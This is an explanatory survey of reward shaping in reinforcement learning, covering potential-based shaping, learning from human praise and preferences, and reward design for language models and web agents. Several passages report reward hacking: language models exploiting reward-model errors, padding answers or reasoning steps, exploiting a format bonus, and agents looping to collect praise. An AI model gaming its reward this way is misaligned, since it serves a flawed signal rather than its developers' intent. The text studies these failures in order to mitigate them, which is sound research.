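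To correct the mismatch, the designer adds b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward for every ordinary step, where r is the usual task reward per step. This is done by adding b / (γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. With r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the potentials fall by 20.

Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid with Manhattan distance as the potential. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned within 250,000 steps if b matched the formula and failed with the other values they tried. When every step cost 1, the right b helped in some runs but not others. Lowering the potentials by 20 also adds 20 to the reward for the last step of an episode, even if the episode ends by running out of time. Some agents kept returning to a place where an episode had run out of time.

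The pattern partly held for DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the reward is −1 per step. Setting b to 1 worked best, as the formula predicts. In cart-pole, where the reward is 1 per step, zero and negative values of b worked better than no shaping, while positive values led to almost immediate failure. This is probably because, with γ = 0.99, setting b to 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so the agent gets a reward of about 100 at once for dropping the pole.

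These results don't contradict the failed shift in SimpleCrossing. That shift changed the reward for an ordinary step by only 0.01, and the learner was PPO.

Multiplying the potential by a constant can't correct the mismatch in the same way, and the size of the potential causes another problem. If a state has a potential of 100 and γ is 0.99, a step must raise the potential by more than about 1.01 to earn a positive shaping reward. Smaller improvements earn a penalty. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially, so that the same amount of progress earns a shaping reward of the same sign everywhere. Designers generally have to find a good scale by trial and error, and Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that this tuning also takes experience. A fair measure of the time saved by shaping would include the experience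 used for tuning.

### The agent's own estimates as a potential

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, so they didn't have to design one. As the agent learns, this potential approaches η/(1 + η) times V*.

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that tabular learning converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In their experiments on 40 Atari games, the best overall value of η was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover it.

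With the best η for each game, DQN's score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. But the researchers picked the best of six values of η for each game after only five runs per value, which favours lucky results.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple method of learning state values, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the learning rate triples. DQN's updates are more complicated, but a comparison with unshaped DQN at several learning rates would have been useful.

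The method also adds no outside knowledge. If a table's values start at zero and the agent has never found a reward, the potential is zero everywhere, so the method can't help the agent find its first reward in a large maze.

### A running humanoid

Robotics researchers usually add shaping rewards directly, without a potential. Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared this approach with potential-based shaping in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run at a commanded speed. They wrote three shaping terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned leg joints. The direct version rewarded the robot for its posture at every step, while the potential-based version rewarded improvements in posture. They ran each version ten times, along with a baseline without shaping.

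All three versions learned to run within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher baseline reward. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The main benefit was that the potential-based terms were easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied each term's weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot sacrifice running for posture. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner has to lean into turns. The potential-based version performed about the same across the whole range. It also held the robot less strictly to the designers' guess about height. The robot ran at an average height of 0.639 metres, compared with 0.596 under direct shaping.

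To get these results, Jeon and colleagues gave up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy. They found training unstable with the correct formula, so they left γ out of the shaping reward while the learner kept a discount factor of 0.99. This is the same as using the correct formula and adding a direct posture reward at one hundredth of the shaping weight. Even with a shaping weight of 10, ten times the tuned value, the direct reward has a weight of only 0.1, compared with 1 to 5 in the ordinary version. The best policy may have changed, but probably not by much.

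## How is a person's praise and criticism turned into a learning signal?

A person who can't write a good potential function can often still tell when an agent is doing well. While watching, they can press one key for "good" and another for "bad". The program receives +1 or −1, and its designer has to decide what the number means. The simplest choice is to treat it as a reward and have the agent maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, but people rarely give praise with that sum in mind.

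Suppose a trainer in the four-cell corridor gives +1 for each move towards the exit and −0.5 for each move away. With γ = 0.9, leaving from cell 3 earns 1, while stepping back and forward forever earns (−0.5 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.1. The best policy under this feedback therefore never leaves. The feedback contains a positive reward cycle, even though a person would understand at once what the trainer wants. To make leaving the better choice, the trainer would have to give a penalty larger than 0.71 for each move away.

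### Why praise adds up to loops

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether real teachers make this mistake. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to follow a path along two edges of the grid to a house and stay out of the garden, which covered the other four tiles. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

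The participants also judged which sequences of treatment a dog would like on balance. For example, 25 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to nothing. By these judgements, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that created at least one loop a dog would want to repeat. One loop ran up the path and back to the start through the garden, and earned an average of +1.20 per lap.

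Across all 24 moves, praise and punishment were almost exactly balanced, so the loops came from where people gave praise, not how much they gave. Fifteen participants mostly praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any move onto the path, even backwards, which rewards a dog for pacing up and down.

Ho and colleagues considered whether people see a scolding as a message but a shock or a biscuit as an incentive. They repeated the experiment with 80 new participants, half of whom could use only physical treatment and half only words. The results were nearly the same, with 36 of 40 people producing loops in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

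None of these dogs exploited a loop, so the participants had no reason to correct their feedback. In later experiments, people taught a dog that improved over time, and then programs that learned in real time, some of which maximised the feedback. The participants still showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. People who receive rewards and punishments also seem to see them as signals. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

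Generous praise can make the problem worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) found that 45 of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car had given more praise than criticism, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

### Feedback as something to predict

TAMER, the best-known early system, learns to predict the trainer's reaction to each action and chooses the action with the best prediction. Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the agent doesn't need to add up praise over time, because a trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. TAMER also ignores the task reward.

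At each time step, the agent checks for new feedback. If the trainer hasn't pressed anything, the agent learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may just be distracted or satisfied.

When feedback arrives, the program has to work out which action it was for. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in Mountain Car the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. They weighted each recent action by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If the key press comes just as a step ends, the latest action gets a weight of 0, the one before it 0.25, and the two before that 0.375 each.

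The program then updates its model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for action a in state s. It predicts the feedback for the weighted mix of recent actions and compares this with the actual feedback. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the model to reduce it. The actions with the largest weights influence the adjustment most.

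Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a). It needs no random exploration if the trainer is attentive, because criticism lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one.

Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. One earlier learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. A genetic algorithm, by contrast, cleared more than 500,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, agents with human trainers also started well, but a tuned reinforcement learner caught up after about five episodes.

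The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which can't learn much from raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They made two changes so that the network could learn from a small amount of feedback:

- Before the person arrived, they trained part of the network to compress two game images, with 51,200 pixels in all, into 100 numbers.
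- They stored every piece of feedback and reused it. The network learned from stored feedback every 10 time steps, while a typical trainer gave new feedback about every 25.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The 15 minutes exclude the image compression and a 10-minute practice session, but the difference is still very large. Bowling also suits this method because a person can easily see whether a throw was good.

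### When the agent looks ahead

In the corridor, a TAMER agent with an accurate model of the trainer's feedback predicts +1 for going right and −0.5 for going left, so it walks straight out. It behaves as if the discount factor γ were 0. A higher γ would help when the trainer's usual route was blocked, because an agent that had learned the goal could find a new one.

In their 2012 work, Knox and Stone tested higher values of γ with 19 models of trainers from the earlier Mountain Car experiment. They used each model's predictions as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner. With γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, reaching the 400-step limit before the goal, and 18 did so with γ = 0.99. Yet every agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

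These people had trained agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and they might have taught differently if the agents had counted future feedback too. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 new people train agents in a small maze, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 during training. Success again fell as γ rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

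Some trainers adapted, including one who noticed that the robot, learning with γ = 0.9, responded only to punishment. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting models contained a positive reward cycle. If the feedback in a cycle averages 0.5 per step, the cycle is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, and a trainer would have to make the route to the goal worth more than that.

Another solution is to change the task so that the agent can keep receiving praise after it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) found that turning simple episodic tasks into continuing ones reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Their VI-TAMER algorithm could then learn from human feedback while taking future rewards into account. But in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) had found that generous feedback caused problems even in continuing tasks if the agent updated nearby states more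 often than distant ones.

TAMER can still loop when γ is 0. If a trainer praises moves in both directions along a path, as many of Ho and colleagues' participants did, an accurate model of that praise gives the agent no reason to prefer going forwards.

### Feedback alongside the task reward

The task reward defines the goal but is often sparse, so an agent can also learn from a trainer's feedback, which is available early but contains mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010) tried eight ways to use both in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. A person first trained a TAMER model, and a reinforcement learner called SARSA(λ) then practised Mountain Car for 500 episodes with the model's help. Knox and Stone used one model from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19.

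The table compares the learner's results when its action values started low with those of SARSA(λ) alone at its best starting values. The weight w shrinks over time.

| How the learner uses Ĥ | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Adds wĤ to the reward | Better during and after learning |
| Takes Ĥ as an extra input | Worse |
| Uses Ĥ as starting values for Q | No consistent gain |
| Adds Ĥ to Q everywhere, with a constant weight | Better during and after learning |
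| Gains an extra action, "do what Ĥ recommends" | Helped only with the best trainer's model |
| Adds wĤ to Q only when choosing an action | Best overall |
| Follows Ĥ with a shrinking probability | Second best during learning |
| Turns Ĥ into a potential function | Little effect |

Three of the four successful methods phase out the human model. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight or probability by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves about 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes. Without this fading, adding wĤ to the reward could change the best policy, because wĤ is not derived from a potential function.

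The last method in the table converts feedback into the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. It sets the potential of each state to the highest predicted feedback for any action there. But if a trainer praises going right equally in every cell of the corridor, the potentials cancel, as they did for the expert's advice to go right. Knox and Stone similarly concluded from their results that people's feedback mostly shows which action is better in a given state and contains little information about which states are better.

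In the best method, later called action biasing, the agent learns Q from the unchanged task reward and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a).

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) then compared action biasing with adding wĤ to the reward while a trainer gave live feedback. The trainer joined at the start, after 20 episodes or after 60, and stayed for 10 episodes. The program gave Ĥ more weight in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback.

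Both methods helped at first. But when the program added the predictions to the reward, performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer left and took about 100 more to recover. Over the whole run, those agents needed an average of 131 to 162 steps per episode, compared with 98 to 104 for agents that used action biasing.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent that receives Ĥ as reward also learns to expect future Ĥ, so its estimates gradually include praise it could collect later. Action biasing has the same effect as adding the two signals with γ = 0 for the human one. It also worked with flawed TAMER models. Some would have sent an agent round in circles forever from certain starting points, but agents that combined them with the task reward did about as well as the others. Both trainers were researchers on the paper, so these results don't show how well an ordinary user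 would do.

### Feedback as a label on the action

Even in action biasing, the designer has to choose a numerical value for "good". *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this choice with an algorithm called Advise. It treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in its state, and assumes that each label is correct with probability C.

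Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose C is 0.8 and a trainer has labelled "go right" in cell 2 as correct three times and wrong once. Δ is 2, so the probability that the action is correct is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. For a less reliable trainer, with C at 0.55, the same labels give only 60%. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the probability is always 50%.

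If only one action can be best, labels for the other actions also count. If going left has one more "wrong" label than "right", the 94% in the first example rises to 98%.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own estimates of how likely each action is to be best, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the agent's experience gives a 40% chance that going right is best and the labels give 94%, the combined probability is about 91%. As the agent gains experience, its own estimates move closer to 0 or 1 and can outweigh a trainer's mistaken labels.

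This approach removes the incentive to loop. Repeated praise can make the agent more certain that a step is right, but it adds nothing to the return, so the agent gains nothing by going back for more praise.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The table shows how much each method raised total reward over 300 episodes compared with the same learner without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Each cell gives Pac-Man first, then Frogger.

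| Simulated trainer | Feedback added to reward | Action biasing | Advise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.54; 0.11 | 0.58; 0.16 | 0.77; 0.45 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | 0.14; 0.03 | 0.16; 0.04 | 0.21; 0.16 |
| Labels half the actions, 80% correctly | 0.17; 0.05 | 0.25; 0.09 | 0.13; 0.22 |
| Labels a tenth of the actions, always correctly | −0.47; 0.00 | −0.33; 0.05 | −0.01; 0.02 |

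Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons and never did much worse than learning without feedback. Adding feedback to the reward created loops even though the trainer was a program with no bias toward praise. In Frogger, agents could loop forever if a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost chased it away.

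The simulated trainer made random, independent errors, as the formula assumes. A real person may misunderstand one situation and give it the same wrong label every time. More labels would then make the agent more confident in the mistake. Griffith and colleagues also did not address delayed reactions.

Advise also needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 lost most of the benefit. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these tests, but it makes a single label decisive if no other label contradicts it, which is dangerous when labels are rare.

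### Feedback as an advantage

TAMER and Advise assume that the right feedback for an action depends only on the action and the state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that it also depends on how well the learner has been doing.

Participants in the study each trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. On the first two walks, each dog cut through the forbidden cells, took an allowed but roundabout route, or took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. The table shows how participants responded to the first step of that walk, on a scale from −50 to +50.

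| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Roundabout route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been doing badly and criticise it otherwise. No single function Ĥ(s, a) can match both responses, because the state and action are the same in both cases.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback is closer to an advantage, which changes as the agent's policy improves. In cell 2 of the corridor, the advantage of going right is about +0.14 for the coin-flipping agent. Once the agent always goes right, the advantage of going right falls to zero and that of going left is about −0.17. A trainer who gives feedback this way gradually stops praising a habit the agent has already learned.

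The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. If a dog already takes the roundabout route every time, the advantage of taking it again is zero, so the harshest feedback should go to the dog that used to take the best route. But people criticised both dogs, with no statistically significant difference between the two. They may have wanted to see improvement and not just consistency. Some models of how people choose between two recorded behaviours also use the advantage, since people seem to consider what is likely to happen next.

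COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α ∇π(s, a) f / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops actions from getting more influence simply because the agent takes them more often.

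Suppose the only parameter for cell 2 is the probability of going right, which starts at 0.5, and α is 0.1. If the agent goes right and the trainer gives +0.14, the probability rises by 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.028. If the agent goes left and the trainer gives −0.14, the probability of going right rises by the same amount.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates increase the agent's expected return until its policy reaches a local optimum, where small changes can't improve it. Real feedback will match the advantage only roughly, because the trainer has to judge the current policy by watching the agent.

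COACH never adds up future praise, so the agent has no incentive to go in circles to collect it. Even if an agent did add up its feedback, feedback that matched the advantage exactly wouldn't keep rewarding a loop, because the average advantage of the agent's own choices is zero in every state. Praising every action equally doesn't bias COACH, but it doesn't teach the agent anything either. If the coin-flipping agent gets +1 for both moves, each move to the right raises the probability of going right by 0.2 and each move to the left lowers it by 0.2, so the changes cancel on average. A trainer who praises both directions along a path is therefore no more help to COACH than to TAMER.

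MacGlashan and colleagues tested a real-time version on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied feedback to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to those before it. Ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 mostly affected actions from the previous second or so, while a special reward of +4 could strengthen actions from several minutes before.

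The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a reward of +4. After that, the robot could find the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and later some for moving towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because TAMER had treated the smaller reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying still was worth. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

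One of the researchers did all the training, using strategies that suit COACH, such as praising less as the robot improved. The comparison therefore shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH, but not whether inexperienced trainers would do better with COACH than with TAMER.

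## What does shaping mean when the reward is learned from human preferences?

Instead of praising or criticising single actions, a person can compare two finished pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one. A preference-based reward model turns these choices into a score for each answer. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, as described by Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

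P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r is the model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If someone chose B in this example, training would raise r(B) and lower r(A).

Developers then freeze the reward model and use it to train a language model. Each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. The only reward is the answer's score, which the language model receives when it finishes the answer.

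A reward learned from human preferences replaces the task reward, because training no longer includes a separately written one. A developer can still add a potential-based term, and the 1999 theorem then guarantees that the best policy under the learned reward stays the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy does what people intended. If the reward model wrongly scores long answers higher, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake.

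A reward model can fit the recorded choices well and still make such mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model also has to be reliable for the outputs that training leads to, which may be quite different from the answers people compared.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons can't identify a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied choices between whole trajectories, assuming that people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. It proved that such choices determine the reward function except for the rewards of moves the agent can never reach and any potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

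In the four-cell corridor, the direct route from cell 1 has a return about 0.15 higher than the route with one step back and forth. Adding the potentials of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 doesn't change this difference, so both reward functions predict that people choose the direct route 54% of the time.

Comparing fragments of trajectories removes this ambiguity in theory. Under the task reward, moving from cell 1 to 2 and from cell 2 to 3 both earn 0, so people should choose each half the time. With the potentials, the moves earn 0.36 and 0.33, so people should choose the first 50.7% of the time. But distinguishing 50.7% from 50% takes more than 10,000 comparisons. The result also assumes that people judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards. If they judge it by the advantage of its actions, the potential cancels again.

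Skalse and colleagues found that inconsistent choices can reveal more than consistent ones, because how often people choose one option over another shows how much better it is. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. If people always prefer A to B and B to C, for example, the values of A, B and C could be 1, 0.6 and 0, or 1, 0.4 and 0. Getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C in the first case and worse in the second.

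If the task stays the same, the undetermined potential is harmless, because it doesn't affect the best policy. The undetermined rewards for unreachable moves become a problem when developers use the reward model in a new environment where the agent can make those moves.

For language models, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons also leave a constant for each prompt undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change any predicted choice.

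### A penalty that changes the best policy on purpose

Most developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, called the reference model. For each token, the penalty is

β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the token, and β sets the strength. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3 and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. The average penalty over a model's own answers is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

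This added reward is not potential-based, and it is supposed to change the best policy. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest score. With it, the best policy gives answer y with probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a version for single steps, with the advantage in place of the score.

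Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and A scores 1 while B scores 2. The best policy gives B about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change this policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z.

The penalty keeps the model closer to the kind of text that the reward model is likely to score reliably. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty weight β from 0.01 to 0.1 when training Gemma2-2B, a small language model. The learned reward fell, but another language model, used as a judge, chose Gemma's answers more often. However, *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which concerns diffusion and flow models, notes that a heavy penalty can slow improvement in true performance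 as well as in the learned reward.

The penalty can also fail when the reward model has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that a few outputs get enormously inflated scores. The model being trained can then raise its average score a great deal while producing such outputs so rarely that the penalty stays small. Fu and colleagues cite this 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues.

### Capping and transforming the score

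Another approach is to limit how much the model can gain from a very high score. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which compares an answer's score r with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(r_ref − r))

This reward is the probability, predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer with the same score as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 1 point more gets 0.73, and one that scores 5 points more gets 0.993. A sixth point adds only 0.004, so training does little to push the model toward extreme scores, which are more likely to be errors.

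PAR doesn't correct a wrong ranking, because an answer with a higher score still earns more. But combined with the drift penalty, it limits how much the best policy can raise the odds of one answer over another, while raw scores set no such limit. With β = 0.1, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods on Gemma2-2B. They trained with PPO, which learns a value estimate (the critic) alongside the policy. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the starting model after one pass through the data, corrected for answer length. A result of 50% would mean no change.

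| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardise by running mean and spread | 0.03% |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log of a PAR-like probability, with a higher reference score | 47.6% |
| Average the weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward was also bounded but failed completely, perhaps because its limits rose with the running mean. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score did reduce exploitation.

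The table mainly shows which methods prevent a collapse. Training on the raw score produced a model that lost almost every comparison with the model it started from and wrote answers more than twice as long. An earlier checkpoint would probably have done much better, so the gap between the methods' best models may be smaller than the gap in the table. Fu and colleagues list a wider window for stopping training among PAR's main benefits.

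Part of PAR's benefit seems to come from helping the critic, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. PAR also beat the raw score with a second algorithm that uses a critic. Its effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

Some reward models score every step of a chain of reasoning, so a language model can earn more reward by adding steps. If each step earns 0.2, fifty steps of filler earn 10. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies, capping the reward for each step or limiting how much it changes between neighbouring steps. The level of the cap matters, because the same filler still earns 5 with a cap of 0.1.

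Keeping an extra reward small doesn't always prevent a model from exploiting it either. In *QuarkMedSearch*, the model exploited a format bonus that made up only a small fraction of its total reward.

### Spreading one score over many tokens

A single score at the end of a long answer doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Chan and colleagues divide the score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token contributes to the model's final calculation. If an answer has four tokens, a score of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are already available, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

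They tested this on three tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average learned reward during training.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the attention method reached the highest reward of ordinary training in less than half as many steps. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain, although an even spread contains no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, ordinary training became unstable, while every method that spread the reward remained stable.

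A higher learned reward could also mean that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors more. As a partial check, Chan and colleagues had an automated judge compare the dialogue models, and it preferred the attention method's answers 69% of the time. They found no sign of extra exploitation but did not study the question fully.

Chan and colleagues also argue that their method is potential-based shaping and therefore safe. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. But the 1999 theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state, which here is the text written so far. The final score and the attention weights depend on text the model hasn't written yet.

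The total reward for each complete answer is still proportional to its original score, so the ranking of complete policies stays the same. The trouble is that PPO judges a token by the rewards that follow it. Suppose a model has written half an answer and can end it in two ways:

| Ending | Final score | Attention on the ending | Reward for the ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 |
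| Second | 2.0 | 20% | 0.4 |

The second answer is better, but PPO would favour the first ending because most of the second answer's reward goes to tokens the model has already written. A true potential function avoids this because later tokens can't change the rewards for earlier ones.

*RED* (2024) fits the theorem more closely. It rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. If the score of an unfinished answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the new token gets a reward of 0.3. The potential is the score of the text so far, and the rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. If there is no discounting and the reward model stays fixed, this meets the theorem's conditions, including a potential of zero at the end. The scores for unfinished answers may be poor, since people usually compare complete ones, but that can only affect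 how fast the language model learns.

*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention as only a rough guide to importance and uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when combined with different sets of the other segments. These values also depend on the finished answer, so they raise the same problem as attention weights.

### Agents that work towards milestones

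Agents that carry out tasks on websites can have a separate test of success, so a task reward is available again. Wang and colleagues used potential differences to train such an agent. A larger language model wrote a list of subgoals for each task, and a second network learned to estimate progress P from 0 to 1. The agent then received

r + α[P(s') − P(s)]

where r is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and α is a weight.

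With this method, Gemma3, a model with 12 billion parameters, succeeded on 43.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 35.1% for WebRL, an earlier training method. Without the progress network, it succeeded on about 35%, so the shaping seems to account for a gain of roughly 8 percentage points, or 13 tasks. The agent got stuck midway less often, but it more often stopped after doing the task incorrectly.

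This method uses the potential form but doesn't meet its conditions. The formula omits γ, the progress network changes during training, and the potential isn't set to zero at the end of an attempt. An agent can therefore keep a reward for progress on a task it fails.

Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting and progress starts at 0. A safe approach always reaches a progress of 0.75 but never succeeds, so it earns 0.75. A risky approach succeeds 30% of the time, earning 2, and otherwise stops at a progress of 0.1, so it earns 0.67 on average. The shaped reward is therefore higher for the approach that never succeeds.

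Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the guarantee to make learning easier, but later write that the shaping doesn't bias the best policy. The subgoals were also imperfect. In a check of recorded attempts, only 60% of the successful ones completed every subgoal.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential from the agent's own attempts. The agent tries each task several times, and the program treats moments with identical observations as the same state. A state's potential is the average discounted result of all visits to it. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Two attempts failed, but in one the agent opened the cabinet, while in the other it tried to walk to the cabinet where it already stood. The potentials gave more credit to opening the cabinet.

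The program adds this signal to the advantage instead of the reward, and Zheng and colleagues state that the method doesn't have the invariance of potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping would leave advantages unchanged. Here γΦ(s') − Φ(s) estimates the advantage, because Φ estimates the state's value and the task reward is zero until the end.

The table compares PGPO with two earlier methods that also compare actions taken in the same state. It gives success rates in per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then for one with 7 billion.

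| Test | GiGPO | HGPO | PGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks, rooms seen in training | 90.2; 93.3 | 92.8; 95.4 | 93.0; 96.5 |
| Household tasks, new rooms | 84.8; 92.2 | 90.2; 92.1 | 88.7; 90.8 |
| Online shopping | 66.5; 77.6 | 71.5; 78.5 | 75.0; 79.1 |

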